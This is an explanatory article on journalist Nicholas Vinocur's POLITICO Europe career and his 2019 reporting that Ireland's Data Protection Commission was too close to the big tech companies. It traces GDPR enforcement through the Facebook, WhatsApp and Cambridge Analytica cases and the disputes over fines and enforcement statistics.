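# Nicholas Vinocur's POLITICO Europe coverage of EU technology policy and AI

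## Vinocur's work at POLITICO and the European rules it covers

Nicholas Vinocur is a Brussels-based journalist and editor-at-large of POLITICO Europe, the European arm of the American political news organisation POLITICO. He has worked there since its launch in 2015, starting as a correspondent in France. He then covered technology, eventually leading the European coverage, and later edited POLITICO Pro, its policy subscription service. His best-documented work on technology is a 2019 investigation in which he argued that Ireland's privacy regulator was too close to the American companies it polices.

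Ireland is important because of the one-stop-shop rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018. Under this rule, one national authority leads each cross-border case against a company. For Meta, Google, Apple and Microsoft, that authority is in Dublin. The EU has since added laws on online platforms, the market conduct of the largest digital companies, and artificial intelligence.

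### From Paris to the technology desk and after

Vinocur was one of POLITICO Europe's founding reporters and worked as a correspondent in France, according to Talking Biz News, a trade site that covers job moves among business journalists. He had previously reported for Reuters from London, Stockholm and Paris. *Politico promotes Vinocur to editor at large* (Ahmed, 2022) dates his arrival at POLITICO to April 2015.

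His move from French politics to technology is harder to date. Ahmed lists "tech editor" among his former jobs, and POLITICO's *Nicholas Vinocur*, a staff page archived in June 2022, adds that he headed the technology coverage in Europe and coordinated a team of journalists. Neither source gives a start date. He was reporting on technology under his own name by 2019, the year of the Irish investigation, and had left the tech editor job by June 2022.

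Jamil Anderlini, POLITICO Europe's editor-in-chief, next named Vinocur policy editor in a new leadership team of seven editors. The June 2022 staff page lists him as "Editor, POLITICO Pro", in charge of the policy output and the Pro teams, which is probably the same post under another title. Pro sells detailed policy news to people who need it for their work. In 2022, POLITICO said Pro covered twelve areas, including technology, and had clients in more than 1,050 organisations across 33 countries. By then Vinocur was as responsible for health and energy coverage as for technology, and was less directly involved in individual stories.

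POLITICO made Vinocur editor-at-large in November 2022, which returned him to writing. Ahmed describes the job as covering major political and policy topics in news and longer analysis, with colleagues in Europe and across the Atlantic. Vinocur was also to join Jacob Hanke Vela on Brussels Playbook, the daily newsletter on EU politics, and write its Friday edition. The newsletter had over 115,000 subscribers that year. By February 2025, Vinocur described himself on his Bluesky profile as co-author of the Monday edition instead.

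In July 2024 he also hosted a special episode of the podcast *EU Confidential* on the second round of France's parliamentary election, filling in for Sarah Wheaton, who usually hosted it that summer. More recently he has appeared on POLITICO's *Brussels Playbook Podcast*, a short briefing that runs from Monday to Thursday. Its regular host is Zoya Sheftalovich, POLITICO's chief EU correspondent. The two co-hosted the episode of 20 October 2026, POLITICO's *Macron and Merz edge closer to a budget deal* (2026), on the EU's long-term budget and its Arctic strategy.

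### What can be attributed to him

An editor chooses and assigns stories, sends drafts back with questions and sometimes rewrites the opening, but readers see almost none of this work. The byline on a POLITICO technology article from Vinocur's years as head of coverage therefore doesn't show whether he contributed a good deal or very little. It is safest to attribute to him only what he signed or said in public.

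The restriction matters most for the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. No known news article on the Act carries Vinocur's byline or credits him as editor. POLITICO's March 2021 article *China wants to dominate AI* reported that Europe would soon propose strict AI rules, and its reprint credits Steven Overly and Melissa Heikkilä (Overly and Heikkila, 2021). POLITICO's 2020 special report *The AI Issue* included articles on police facial recognition and the weak point of Europe's AI strategy, but its contents list gives no bylines or editors' credits.

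Vinocur became editor-at-large in November 2022, and by June 2023, when the European Parliament voted on its version of the Act, the desk had another editor. POLITICO's podcast on that vote, *Artificial intelligence and the EU's attempt to regulate it*, featured Aoife White as technology and competition editor and Mark Scott as chief technology correspondent. Later that year, Scott returned with Gian Volpicelli for POLITICO's *The race to regulate AI before it's too late*, an episode about the British AI safety summit and other rule-making that week.

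This leaves a period, roughly from the 2020 special report to 2022, when he could have shaped POLITICO's coverage of the Act as an editor, since the European Commission published its proposal in April 2021. That is plausible, but only a guess. The missing bylines are also weak evidence, because much of POLITICO Pro's coverage is behind a paywall and a search could easily miss an article there.

Vinocur's own work on privacy is well documented, but POLITICO's privacy coverage also needs careful attribution because several of its reporters covered technology. *Politico hires Kayali to cover tech in Europe* (Roush, 2018) reported that Laura Kayali was hired for the subject in the autumn of 2018. She had earlier contributed to Morning Tech, the daily technology newsletter for Pro subscribers. *Manancourt joins Politico tech team* (Ahmed, 2019) reported that Vincent Manancourt joined in December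 2019 with data protection as a dedicated beat. He arrived after the Irish investigation had appeared, so POLITICO's later reporting on the Irish regulator cannot be assumed to be Vinocur's.

Brussels Playbook has co-authors, so a sentence in a Monday edition is not necessarily Vinocur's. His Bluesky feed mixes his own posts with reposts, which show what caught his attention but are not his writing.

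### The AI Act and the two laws on digital companies

In a post on 16 February 2025, Vinocur wrote that Europe was "stuck with its tech rules" and listed four laws that do quite different things: the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act, the AI Act and the GDPR.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) calls it the first omnibus AI regulation and traces its structure to European product-safety law, which requires makers to show that a machine or a toy is safe before selling it. The Act sorts AI systems into tiers by risk. It bans a few uses, places heavy duties on systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and sets far fewer requirements for the rest.

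The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms handle content. Platforms must act on reports of illegal material and explain their decisions to remove posts. The biggest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce the wider risks their services create. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) addresses the market power of a small number of very large companies, which the law calls gatekeepers. For example, it forbids them from ranking their own products above a competitor's in search results.

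The European Commission itself enforces the DMA, and the DSA's duties on wider risks, against the largest companies. GDPR enforcement works differently, and most of the argument about Ireland is about that difference.

### How a GDPR case works

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A company needs one of six legal grounds to use such data, such as the person's consent or the need to carry out a contract with them. It must also explain what it does with the data. A serious violation can lead to a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National regulators enforce the GDPR, and Ireland's is the Data Protection Commission (DPC).

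A complaint against Facebook that began in Vienna shows how the regulators divide the work. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed it with Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a Facebook user on 25 May 2018, the first day the GDPR applied. Facebook had just told its users to accept new terms or leave. noyb argued that this consent was forced and therefore invalid. Facebook replied that its legal ground was a contract rather than consent. It said the terms formed that contract, and personalised advertising was part of the service the contract promised.

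The Austrian authority accepted the complaint because people may complain to the regulator where they live, but it could not decide the case. Facebook has users across the EU and its main European establishment in Dublin, so under the one-stop-shop the DPC became the lead regulator, which runs a cross-border case, and the complaint went to Ireland. The Austrian authority remained the complainant's point of contact. It and every other authority whose residents the case affected kept a right to be heard later.

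Groups elsewhere in Europe also had their cases handled by regulators in other countries. Gladicheva (2019), in *Tech giants' easy GDPR ride could create political pressure to enforce*, reported that a French organisation, La Quadrature du Net, might start pressing its own regulator to follow up on cases that authorities were investigating in Ireland and Luxembourg, where the American companies had their European headquarters.

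The DPC opened its inquiry in August 2018. During an inquiry, the lead regulator establishes the facts, questions the company and takes written arguments from both sides. Opening an inquiry does not count as an enforcement action, which is a binding decision such as a fine or an order to change conduct. The GDPR set no deadline for finishing an inquiry. The EU adopted a supplementary regulation in November 2025 that sets a deadline, normally 15 months, but it applies only from 2027.

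The lead regulator circulates a draft decision at the end of the inquiry. The DPC sent out its draft in the Facebook case in October 2021. It found that Facebook had not been open enough about its use of data, and proposed a fine of between 28 and 36 million euros. But it sided with Facebook on the central question of the complaint, concluding that the company could in principle rely on the contract.

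The other authorities then have four weeks to object, and their objections must be specific and reasoned. If the lead regulator agrees with the objections, it circulates a revised draft. Ten of the 47 authorities involved objected to the Irish draft (the German states have their own authorities, so there are more authorities than countries). The ten thought a social network could perform its contract with a user without personalised advertising. The DPC disagreed and did not change its draft.

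Such a deadlock goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is made up of the heads of the national authorities and the supervisor for the EU's own institutions. The board rules only on the points raised in the objections, and its ruling binds the lead regulator. It needs a two-thirds majority, or a simple majority if it cannot reach two-thirds within two months. On 5 December 2022 it ruled against the DPC on the contract and instructed it to raise the fine.

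The lead regulator nonetheless writes and issues the final decision, and has a month to do so. The DPC adopted its decision on 31 December 2022. It fined Meta, as Facebook's parent company was now called, 210 million euros and ordered it to bring its use of data into line within three months. Anyone reading only the announcement would have seen a large Irish fine, though it was some six or seven times what the DPC had proposed.

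A company can then appeal the final decision in the national courts of the lead regulator's country, in this case Ireland, and Meta announced that it would. Challenges to the EDPB's rulings go to the EU's own courts. The DPC brought one in this case because the board had also told it to open a further investigation into Facebook's data use, which the DPC argued the board had no power to order. The EU's General Court ruled against the DPC in January 2025.

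The case took 55 months from complaint to final decision. The DPC circulated its draft after about 40 months, the board ruled 14 months later, and the last step took under four weeks. Other regulators can change a draft substantially once they receive it, as the Facebook fine shows, but until then they mostly wait. In an emergency, a national authority may impose measures on its own territory for up to three months. For an ordinary complaint, the lead regulator controls the pace, the scope of the inquiry and the first draft of the decision.

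## The 2019 case that Ireland was too close to the companies it regulates

Vinocur argued that Ireland's regulator used its control over the pace and scope of inquiries to avoid decisions, and that it did so because the country depended on American technology companies. He made the case in *How one country blocks the world on data privacy*, which POLITICO published on 24 April 2019, eleven months after the GDPR began to apply. He also answered readers' questions in a public Reddit session, posting from the account politico and signing his answers "Nick".

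He told them he had reported the story for ten months and had two main questions. The first was whether the regulator was ready to take tough measures against companies that Ireland's economy relied on, and his answer was "probably not". The second was whether it was fully independent, had the powers it needed and acted in the interests of some 500 million Europeans, and his answer was "no".

### Inaction and its possible causes

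Ireland had fewer than five million people, and Vinocur put the technology industry at an estimated 10 percent of its GDP. In the article he wrote that Ireland had "a long history of catering to the very companies it is supposed to oversee". CircleID (2019) quoted the passage, in which he wrote that Ireland had attracted Silicon Valley firms with low taxes, access to senior officials and help finding money for new headquarters. On Reddit he wrote that challenging the big technology companies was "a bit of a taboo" in Ireland, and that he thought the Irish might be worried about scaring away Facebook or Google.

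His main evidence on the first question was how little the regulator had done. Ireland had received 1,928 complaints in roughly the first year of the GDPR and had taken no enforcement action against a big technology company, according to Biometric Update's summary of the article, *Politico reports lax Irish GDPR enforcement protects Facebook use of facial biometrics*. The DPC did have inquiries open, seven of them involving Facebook.

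The lack of decisions proves little by itself, because when the article appeared, even an inquiry opened on the GDPR's first day would have been within the 15 months that the EU later set as the normal limit. The steps the DPC had not taken are better evidence. It had opened no inquiry into Google's sharing of information, and explained that the paperwork making it Google's lead regulator was incomplete. That paperwork was reportedly finished in January 2019, but by late April the DPC had still announced nothing. A source also told Vinocur that the DPC had never sent staff to Facebook's Dublin headquarters for its investigations.

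Vinocur described the regulator as preferring "engagement", meaning that it consulted companies whenever it could and avoided disruptive enforcement. Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner who founded noyb, told him, "They've basically gotten smarter about not doing things."

The evidence on independence is more circumstantial. The DPC gets its money through Ireland's Justice Ministry, and Vinocur reported that this might expose it to interference from officials with close ties to the industry. He contrasted this with funding by the industry, but that would make the DPC dependent on the companies it regulates. He also told Reddit readers that Gary Davis, who had overseen the Facebook audit described below, now worked for Apple. These facts show how officials or companies could have influenced the DPC, but they include no case of a minister or a company getting it to drop an investigation.

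So Vinocur gave his firmer answer to the question on which he had weaker evidence. But his second question combined several issues, and a regulator can be independent and still lack power. On Reddit he said the DPC's staff was far too small for the companies it policed, and that a court case against Facebook or Google could cost it millions. Both are reasons for a regulator to be cautious even if it isn't too close to the companies.

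### The Facebook audits and Cambridge Analytica

Vinocur said Ireland's 2011 audit of Facebook was one of the things that surprised him most. The regulator, then called the Data Protection Commissioner, carried it out between October and December that year, partly in response to complaints from the group Europe-versus-Facebook. The audit covered Facebook Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for all users outside the United States and Canada.

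One issue was that when a Facebook user installed an outside app, the default settings let it also take data about the user's friends without informing them. EPIC (2018), an American privacy organisation, noted in its account of the Irish audits that the auditors found the safeguards for third-party apps did not keep user data secure. Their overall judgement was friendlier. The abstract of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Facebook Ireland Ltd* (2011) credited the company with "a positive approach and commitment" to its users' privacy.

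A second audit, the Data Protection Commissioner's *Facebook Ireland Ltd* (2012), followed on 21 September 2012. This time the regulator found a "satisfactory response" on preventing apps from reaching information without authorisation. On Reddit, Vinocur called the result "basically a clean bill of health". That is slightly too strong, since the lawyer John Magee pointed out at the time that several recommendations were still unmet and that the regulator had given Facebook four weeks to deal with them.

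Fourteen months later, in November 2013, an app built by the researcher Aleksandr Kogan began collecting the data that went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. It continued until May 2015. *Facebook Privacy Scandal* (2018), a resolution by Germany's data protection authorities (DSK), put the number of people affected at 87 million, including 2.7 million Europeans.

Vinocur reported Facebook's claim that the Irish regulator had never requested a change that would have prevented this, but the regulator's account differs. In March 2018, its spokesman said the regulator's assessment was that apps' collection of friends' profile data "could not be justified", according to The Irish Times' *2,000 EU internet connections ‘linked to US data scandal’*. The regulator told Facebook so in both 2011 and 2012, according to Irish Legal News' *Facebook resisted Irish data protection clampdown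 in 2011*. Facebook replied that the data improved people's experience inside apps and that its contracts barred developers from passing the data on. Facebook did not restrict access to friends' data until 2014.

The regulator's objection to the practice and its description of Facebook's response as satisfactory may have been about different things. In 2012 it was satisfied with what Facebook did to stop *unauthorised* access, whereas the default settings authorised apps to take friends' data. That would make the record more consistent, but it does little to excuse the regulator, which thought the practice unjustified and let it continue. In 2014 Billy Hawkes, then the commissioner, even told the journalist Derek Scally that Facebook was complying with Irish and European law.

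Scally recalled that conversation in *Ireland has failed to regulate Facebook on behalf of Europe*, an opinion piece The Irish Times published the month the scandal broke. He wrote that the office had spent years in talks with Facebook but had ruled quickly against a veterinary practice and a leisure centre. Hawkes had defended his approach to Scally in 2013, saying it was good to use "powers of persuasion backed up by enforcement powers".

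Whether persuasion worked depends on why Facebook changed its platform in 2014. Facebook told Vinocur that it had acted on its own initiative. When asked whether the change came from regulatory pressure or an ordinary software update, the regulator told The Irish Times only that data protection required an "iterative approach". Helen Dixon, Hawkes's successor, gave a parliamentary committee a similar answer in April 2018. The Irish Times' *Cambridge Analytica coverage ‘has led to confusion’* reports her saying that Facebook had rejected the recommendation and that her office had persisted. This is probably the testimony that Vinocur dated to 2017 on Reddit.

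Vinocur thought it plausible that the continuing private talks had led Facebook to cut off Kogan's app and others like it, but he added, "That is my analysis - not the reporting." If he was right, the regulator had more influence than its critics acknowledge, and "engagement" did eventually produce a result. But it came too late, because Kogan's app was already collecting data by then.

An earlier Irish order might not have prevented the scandal. Most of the people affected were American, and Facebook Ireland was not responsible for American users. A ban in 2012 would have protected them only if Facebook had changed the platform for everyone, as it did in 2014. But it could have protected many of the 2.7 million Europeans affected. The regulator counted fewer than 2,000 EU internet addresses among the 270,000 people who downloaded the app, so nearly all of those Europeans must have been friends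 of people who had installed it, and the regulator had objected to the use of friends' data. The audits are strong evidence that Ireland was slow to act on a problem it had identified, but weaker evidence that it could have stopped Cambridge Analytica.

### Facial recognition and WhatsApp

After the 2012 audit, Facebook stopped using facial recognition in Europe to suggest names for people in photos, and deleted the face data it had stored. It brought the feature back in 2018 as the GDPR took effect, this time asking users to opt in.

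The difficulty was that, to find the face of a user who had agreed, the software might have to scan the faces of other people in the picture who had not. Dublin privacy lawyer Simon McGarr told Vinocur that Facebook argued this did not count as processing biometric data because the company never took the last step of identifying those people. McGarr called that argument "cloud cuckoo land". People who had attended a meeting with Facebook before the relaunch also told Vinocur that the company had received warnings of a possible GDPR violation.

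On Reddit, Vinocur said that Facebook had brought the tool back "with the tacit approval of the Irish regulator". The regulator had not publicly approved it. In April 2018 it said that it was questioning whether Facebook needed to scan all faces, and that the feature's compliance was "not settled" (Meyer, 2018, *Facebook Really Wants to Bring Back Its Face-Scanning Tech in Europe*). A year later, the DPC's spokesman told Vinocur that it had not yet determined whether a formal investigation was necessary. The feature had been running in the meantime, so "tacit approval" fairly describes what the delay meant for Facebook, though it misstates the regulator's public position.

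Vinocur said less about WhatsApp, which Facebook owns. A Reddit reader asked why Facebook could resume taking WhatsApp users' data after the GDPR took effect, when Hamburg's regulator had earlier ruled against it. He called this "pretty baffling" and suggested that the new law had ended earlier national bans. He then moved on to facial recognition and did not explain why Ireland had issued no decision of its own. Elsewhere in the session, he said several German authorities had publicly criticised Ireland for failing to act on both matters.

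### Sheryl Sandberg's approaches to Enda Kenny

The lobbying that Vinocur described happened before the GDPR became law. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, met Enda Kenny, Ireland's prime minister, at Davos in early 2014 and wrote to him afterwards. The Irish Independent obtained the correspondence under freedom of information law, and Quartz summarised it. Sandberg thanked Kenny for his position on the draft privacy law and wrote that he and his staff had "really internalized our concerns".

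Hawkes was leaving his post as regulator, and in a later letter that year Sandberg said she hoped his replacement would "establish a collaborative working relationship with companies like ours". She also argued for a single European regulator, and warned that without one "companies will revisit their investment strategies for the EU market".

Vinocur told Reddit readers that some technology companies had "threatened implicitly" to withdraw investment, and Sandberg's sentence fits that description. But she was writing about investment in the whole EU and a rule still under negotiation, not about punishing Ireland for a fine. She was also asking for something that would suit Ireland, since a single regulator for Facebook would be Irish. Her letters show that Facebook wanted a cooperative regulator and said so to the head of the government, but not that this influenced the choice of Dixon.

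In March 2019, a few weeks before Vinocur's article, the Observer reported a more serious allegation, based on an internal Facebook memo. The memo described Kenny as a "friend of Facebook" who had offered to use Ireland's 2013 presidency of the EU to influence the privacy law. Kenny made no comment, according to the Irish Examiner's *Enda Kenny refuses to comment on claims in Facebook documents*. The regulator's office told The Journal (2019) that it had "categorically" never been lobbied by Kenny or his staff, which leaves open whether Facebook's pressure on Kenny affected who got the job.

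In *The world will be watching our dealings with multinationals*, an Irish Times columnist doubted that the lobbying had changed much. The columnist argued that Facebook's employees had an interest in telling their superiors they had won over a prime minister, and that Irish politicians are practised at flattering visitors without promising anything. Facebook had not won the one-stop-shop either, since it was already in the first draft of the GDPR. The columnist still found the attempt to influence the regulator's appointment the most worrying part of the story.

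Ireland's choice of regulators became contentious again in 2025, when it made Niamh Sweeney, a former Facebook lobbyist, a data protection commissioner. RTÉ's *Privacy groups raise concerns over new Data Protection Commissioner* reported that privacy groups wrote to the government to object. The Department of Justice was "fully satisfied" with the appointment, according to the Irish Examiner's *Department 'fully satisfied' with appointment of ex-Meta lobbyist to Data Protection Commission*.

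### Is lobbying less effective in the EU?

Vinocur told a Reddit reader that lobbying was "often less effective in the EU" than in Washington state, especially when a law would mainly affect foreign companies. He said Microsoft had helped write a privacy bill there and had removed the threat of serious penalties.

The companies are still lobbying in Brussels. According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign on lobbying, the technology industry's annual spending on lobbying there rose by about a third, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. A company may spend more because lobbying works, or because it keeps losing and the EU keeps passing laws that affect it, so the increase doesn't show whether the lobbying succeeded.

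A better test is what happened to particular laws. Google boasted internally that it had delayed the EU's ePrivacy regulation, a 2017 proposal to protect people from commercial tracking online, according to court documents described in Social Europe's *Facebook Files and ePrivacy lobbying expose the power of Big Tech* (2021). Amazon also claimed a victory on the regulation. These boasts deserve the same suspicion as Facebook's memo about Kenny, but the proposal was still not law four years after the Commission made it. The GDPR supports Vinocur's view better, since the European Parliament toughened the draft despite Facebook's efforts. But his own investigation suggests that losing the argument over a law in Brussels can do a company little harm if the regulator in Dublin rarely acts.

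### The December 2019 follow-up

POLITICO returned to the subject in December 2019. Vinocur probably wrote the new article, but summaries of it credit POLITICO rather than a named reporter. In its best-known quotation, a spokesperson for Hamburg's data protection authority said that "we have a huge problem" with enforcement in cross-border cases, especially against global companies. The spokesperson called it "absolutely unsatisfactory" that the biggest alleged violations, affecting millions of people, were still far from any sanction. Dixon answered that the investigations would take "as long as it takes to do it properly", according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

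The article also covered criticism of Luxembourg's regulator, as the law firm Fox Rothschild's blog post *Wherefore art thou GDPR?* (2020) noted. POLITICO described that regulator as silent about its cases. Complaints from Schrems and consumer groups had stalled, including noyb's complaint against Facebook.

MediaPost's *GDPR Is Not Being Enforced, Regulators Say* reports that, by POLITICO's count, the only GDPR fine on an American technology giant so far was France's €50 million penalty against Google in January 2019. Ireland reportedly completed the paperwork to become Google's lead regulator that same month. France could probably act because no other country was yet in charge. This suggests that an authority acting alone could reach a decision within the GDPR's first year. But this was only one case, and France did not have to consult dozens of other regulators about a draft.

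Official complaints from Germany support the article's account of the delays. In answers to an EU questionnaire, most German data protection authorities reported problems working with other regulators. In many cases lead regulators sent draft decisions late or only after repeated requests, and in some they had sent nothing after several months. The German authorities thought this was probably due to a shortage of staff. They did not mention closeness to the companies, though regulators might hesitate to accuse a colleague of that in an official document.

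Johannes Caspar, the head of Hamburg's data protection authority, told POLITICO in 2020 that "the whole system doesn't work", in an interview that PYMNTS reported. Vinocur had made a similar point to Reddit readers the year before, when he described the European Data Protection Board as "sort of a consultative body and not really an authority". That understated the board's power to overrule a lead regulator, but the board had little chance to use it in 2019 because the other regulators were mostly still waiting for draft decisions.

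## The regulator's defence and the enforcement record since

The DPC responded the day after Vinocur's article appeared, telling the Irish radio station Newstalk that it had 16 investigations into large technology companies under way. Graham Doyle, its head of communications, added that any sanction would have "the input of all EU data protection agencies" (McNeice, 2019, *Data Protection Commission refutes criticism of its relationships with big tech*). If so, Ireland could hardly shield Facebook by itself. But the lead regulator decides when the others receive a draft decision, and by April 2019 the DPC had not sent them one in any of these cases.

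Helen Dixon, the commissioner, gave a fuller defence to a US Senate committee on 1 May. In *Statement of Helen Dixon* (2019), she reported 51 large-scale investigations, 17 of them into the big platforms. She said that the GDPR rests on principles such as fairness and transparency and does not explicitly prohibit any commercial use of personal data. Her staff therefore had to work out what a principle required of a particular service, then prove that the company had not complied. In one complaint, a user wanted data that a platform kept in a "data warehouse". The platform replied that it stored the data by date rather than by person, and that the user would not understand it. The DPC first had to decide whether the user had any right to the data.

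That complaint appears to be one against Meta that was still open more than six years later. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes an inquiry into a 2018 request for information in Meta's databases that users could not get through its automated tools. The DPC issued a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, and Meta went to court to challenge it in December. The court challenge fits Dixon's account of how hard companies fight, but the DPC had taken some seven years to issue the draft.

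Dixon also told the senators that the first investigations would finish over the summer of 2019. They didn't, and she explained the delay that autumn in an interview for *‘We have a huge problem’*, POLITICO's December follow-up. She said the law was untested and a decision had to withstand scrutiny from 28 countries and then a national court. Companies also had a right of reply that her office could not hurry. "It's simply not a process that we control end-to-end," she said.

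The DPC also defended its practice of consulting companies. Its *Statement from DPC regarding allegations made in media publications* said that giving advice is a statutory duty and that companies that consult the DPC remain responsible for complying with the law. IAPP's *The Irish DPC is fit* similarly argued that the GDPR lists advice among a regulator's tasks. Dixon told Newstalk that companies like "to be pushed to make improvements before they launch the product". That is a reasonable case for talking to companies, but Facebook had relaunched facial recognition while the DPC was still asking questions about it.

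### Objections to the article

Daragh O Brien, a Dublin privacy consultant quoted in Vinocur's article, believed that it misquoted him and was not entirely fair. The security writer Bruce Schneier recorded this in a note he added on 13 May to his blog post *Why Isn't GDPR Being Enforced?* (2019). A reader of the blog linked to O Brien's own account, which he had published on the website of the consultancy Castlebridge the day after the article. Schneier's note doesn't identify the disputed quotation, and there is no known correction from POLITICO. O Brien regularly criticised the DPC and had no obvious reason to protect it. In October 2019 he asked the European Commission to intervene over Irish enforcement. His objection is a reason to be careful with what the article attributes to him, but it has no bearing on the DPC's record.

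Newstalk quoted the article as saying that Ireland had "yet to take a single action" against big technology companies such as Facebook and Google. The station's Jess Kelly called this "factually inaccurate", because the DPC had taken a case about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States as far as the EU's Court of Justice. On POLITICO's American site, however, Vinocur opened by saying, correctly, that Ireland had "yet to bring an enforcement action against a big tech firm". Kelly's objection applies only to the looser wording, which may come from another edition or from further down the article.

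Dixon went further in December 2021, telling RTÉ radio that a 2019 POLITICO piece, presumably Vinocur's, had been "roundly debunked", according to The Irish Times' *Dixon defends data regulator from MEPs’ attack*. She said it claimed that Ireland had set up the DPC to support industrial development rather than protect people's rights. Vinocur's opening was milder, accusing Ireland of a history of catering to the companies. The newspaper's report gives no details of who debunked the piece or how. The central fact in Vinocur's piece held for well over a year after publication, since the DPC's first decision as lead regulator against a big technology company, a fine on Twitter, came only at the end of 2020.

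### Did the Facebook court case count as action?

The case Kelly had in mind began in 2013, when Max Schrems complained to the Irish regulator that American intelligence agencies could access Facebook users' data once it left Europe. The DPC went to court instead of ruling on the complaint, and POLITICO reported that this decision had drawn criticism at the Court of Justice.

The litigation still had large effects. In 2020 the court struck down Privacy Shield, an agreement that more than five thousand companies relied on to send data across the Atlantic. In May 2023 the DPC fined Meta more than a billion dollars and ordered it to stop sending European Facebook users' data to the United States, as the Columbia Journalism Review reported. The DPC had proposed only the order, and the EDPB made it add the fine.

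So Kelly was right that the DPC had done something important, and it may have mattered more than an early fine would have. But Facebook itself faced no order to stop until ten years after the complaint, and even then it had a five-month grace period and planned to appeal. A court case can settle what the law means, and an inquiry can prompt a company to change a product, but neither obliges the company to make that change. Vinocur was asking whether Ireland would take tough measures, so he had good reason to look for binding decisions.

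### Two percent or more than half

In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, reported in *Economic & Reputational Risk of the DPC’s Failure* that the DPC had issued final decisions in four of the 196 cases it led, or 2 percent. The figures came from Ulrich Kelber, Germany's federal data protection commissioner. Later that year ICCL said the DPC had reached draft decisions in 2 percent of 164 cases, which is three or four.

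Dixon called the second figure "completely meaningless". She said the DPC had handled 1,300 cross-border cases and resolved over 700 of them, or about 54 percent.

The totals differ partly because ICCL counted cases in which the DPC was lead regulator, while Dixon's 1,300 probably included many more individual complaints. The bigger reason is that ICCL counted only decisions, whereas Dixon counted every resolution, including amicable ones in which a company might end the complaint by handing over the complainant's data.

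The DPC reported that it concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, 163 of them amicably (78 percent) and six by decision (3 percent). Four of the six decisions ended in a reprimand, two found no infringement, and none led to a fine.

An amicable resolution may be what a person wants if a company has ignored a request for their data, but it does little for the company's other users because nobody has ruled on whether the practice was lawful. Dixon's rate is therefore the better measure of how the DPC served people who complained, and ICCL's is closer to what Vinocur was asking. The two sides had a similar argument in 2023 over how often other regulators had overruled Ireland. ICCL's figure left out amicable resolutions, and Dixon replied, "I'm not sure it is even a statistic", according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Statement on remarks by Data Protection Commissioner* (2023).

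### Closeness to industry or lack of means?

The DPC had 135 staff in the spring of 2019, when it oversaw most of the large American internet companies in Europe. Its budget for 2020 rose by €1.6 million to €16.9 million, and Dixon complained that the increase was less than a third of what it had requested. Kelber warned of "misery" at the Irish office and offered German help. O Brien said the office was handling email and cases with the same basic technology he had used at a telecoms company in 1997.

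However, Dixon told POLITICO that the shortfall would not affect investigations or the DPC's ability to fight expensive court cases. She may have been reluctant to tell the companies that her office couldn't afford to take them on, but if she was right, a lack of money doesn't explain why the decisions were late.

The DPC has since grown to 295 staff at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as in 2019, and its 2025 budget of €29.12 million was about 72 percent above the 2020 figure. Most of its large fines also came after 2020. This fits the explanation that it had lacked resources, but its early inquiries would have been reaching their final stages by then anyway. ICCL accepted in 2021 that slowing budget growth was probably a significant factor, but added that the DPC's problems "may be due to more than lack of investment".

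The best evidence for something more than a staff shortage is the content of the draft decisions. Regulators from seven countries criticised the DPC's draft on Twitter. The Italian regulator thought the documentation was inadequate, and the French regulator said the DPC had relied on Twitter's own statements instead of investigating. Dixon accused her counterparts of failing "to understand key concepts". A staff shortage could explain thin documentation, but it is a poor explanation for the fines the DPC proposed in the Facebook and WhatsApp cases, which were far below what the other regulators wanted, because proposing a larger fine doesn't take more staff.

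Low proposed fines still don't prove that the DPC was favouring industry, since an honest difference of legal opinion could also explain them. Bojana Bellamy, whose policy group's members include Google and Facebook, told POLITICO that liberal regulators in countries like Ireland see things differently from their "more legalistic" German colleagues.

Closeness to the companies is also hard to separate from a lack of resources, because the Irish government both courts the companies and sets the DPC's budget. A government that wanted a gentle regulator could underfund it. There is no direct evidence that Ireland did so, and the DPC's growth from 27 staff in 2014 to 135 in 2019 counts against it.

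More recently Dixon has put more weight on procedure. In May 2026, two years after leaving the DPC, she said that the GDPR had never laid down detailed steps for cross-border cases. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR not useful for systemic issues* (2026), this lack of detail led to disputes "at every single step" of the early cases. Almost every big case involved a dispute over the company's legal status, such as whether its main establishment was in Ireland. She called the one-stop-shop "at best a partial success".

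### The WhatsApp case

The WhatsApp case was supposed to produce the DPC's first big decision. The DPC opened an inquiry in December 2018 into whether the service told people enough about what it did with their data, including what it shared with Facebook. Dixon promised a draft decision for December 2019, then moved the date to "early in the new year". The other regulators received it in December 2020, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The action brought by WhatsApp Ireland against Binding Decision 1/2021* (2026).

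The DPC proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Other regulators objected, and the dispute went to the EDPB, which told the DPC to reconsider the amount. In 2021 the DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million, at least four and a half times what it had proposed.

WhatsApp then asked the EU's General Court to annul the EDPB's ruling. In December 2022 the court refused to hear the case, reasoning that WhatsApp could challenge only the final Irish decision, in an Irish court. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice held that WhatsApp could challenge the EDPB's ruling directly, because it had left the DPC no discretion, and sent the case back to the General Court. The EU courts had still not considered whether WhatsApp broke the law, more than seven years after the inquiry began.

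Dixon was right that a decision would have to survive years of litigation. But the courts had nothing to do with the missed date in 2019 or the low proposed fine. The 2026 ruling could also slow later cases, because companies can now challenge an EDPB ruling in Luxembourg while they appeal against the fine in Dublin.

### Billions in fines, little of it collected

The DPC had issued €4.04 billion in GDPR fines by the end of 2025. By September 2026 the total was about €4.5 billion, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, or less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). In 2025 the DPC collected €125,000, all from a public education body in Dublin that did not contest the fine in court.

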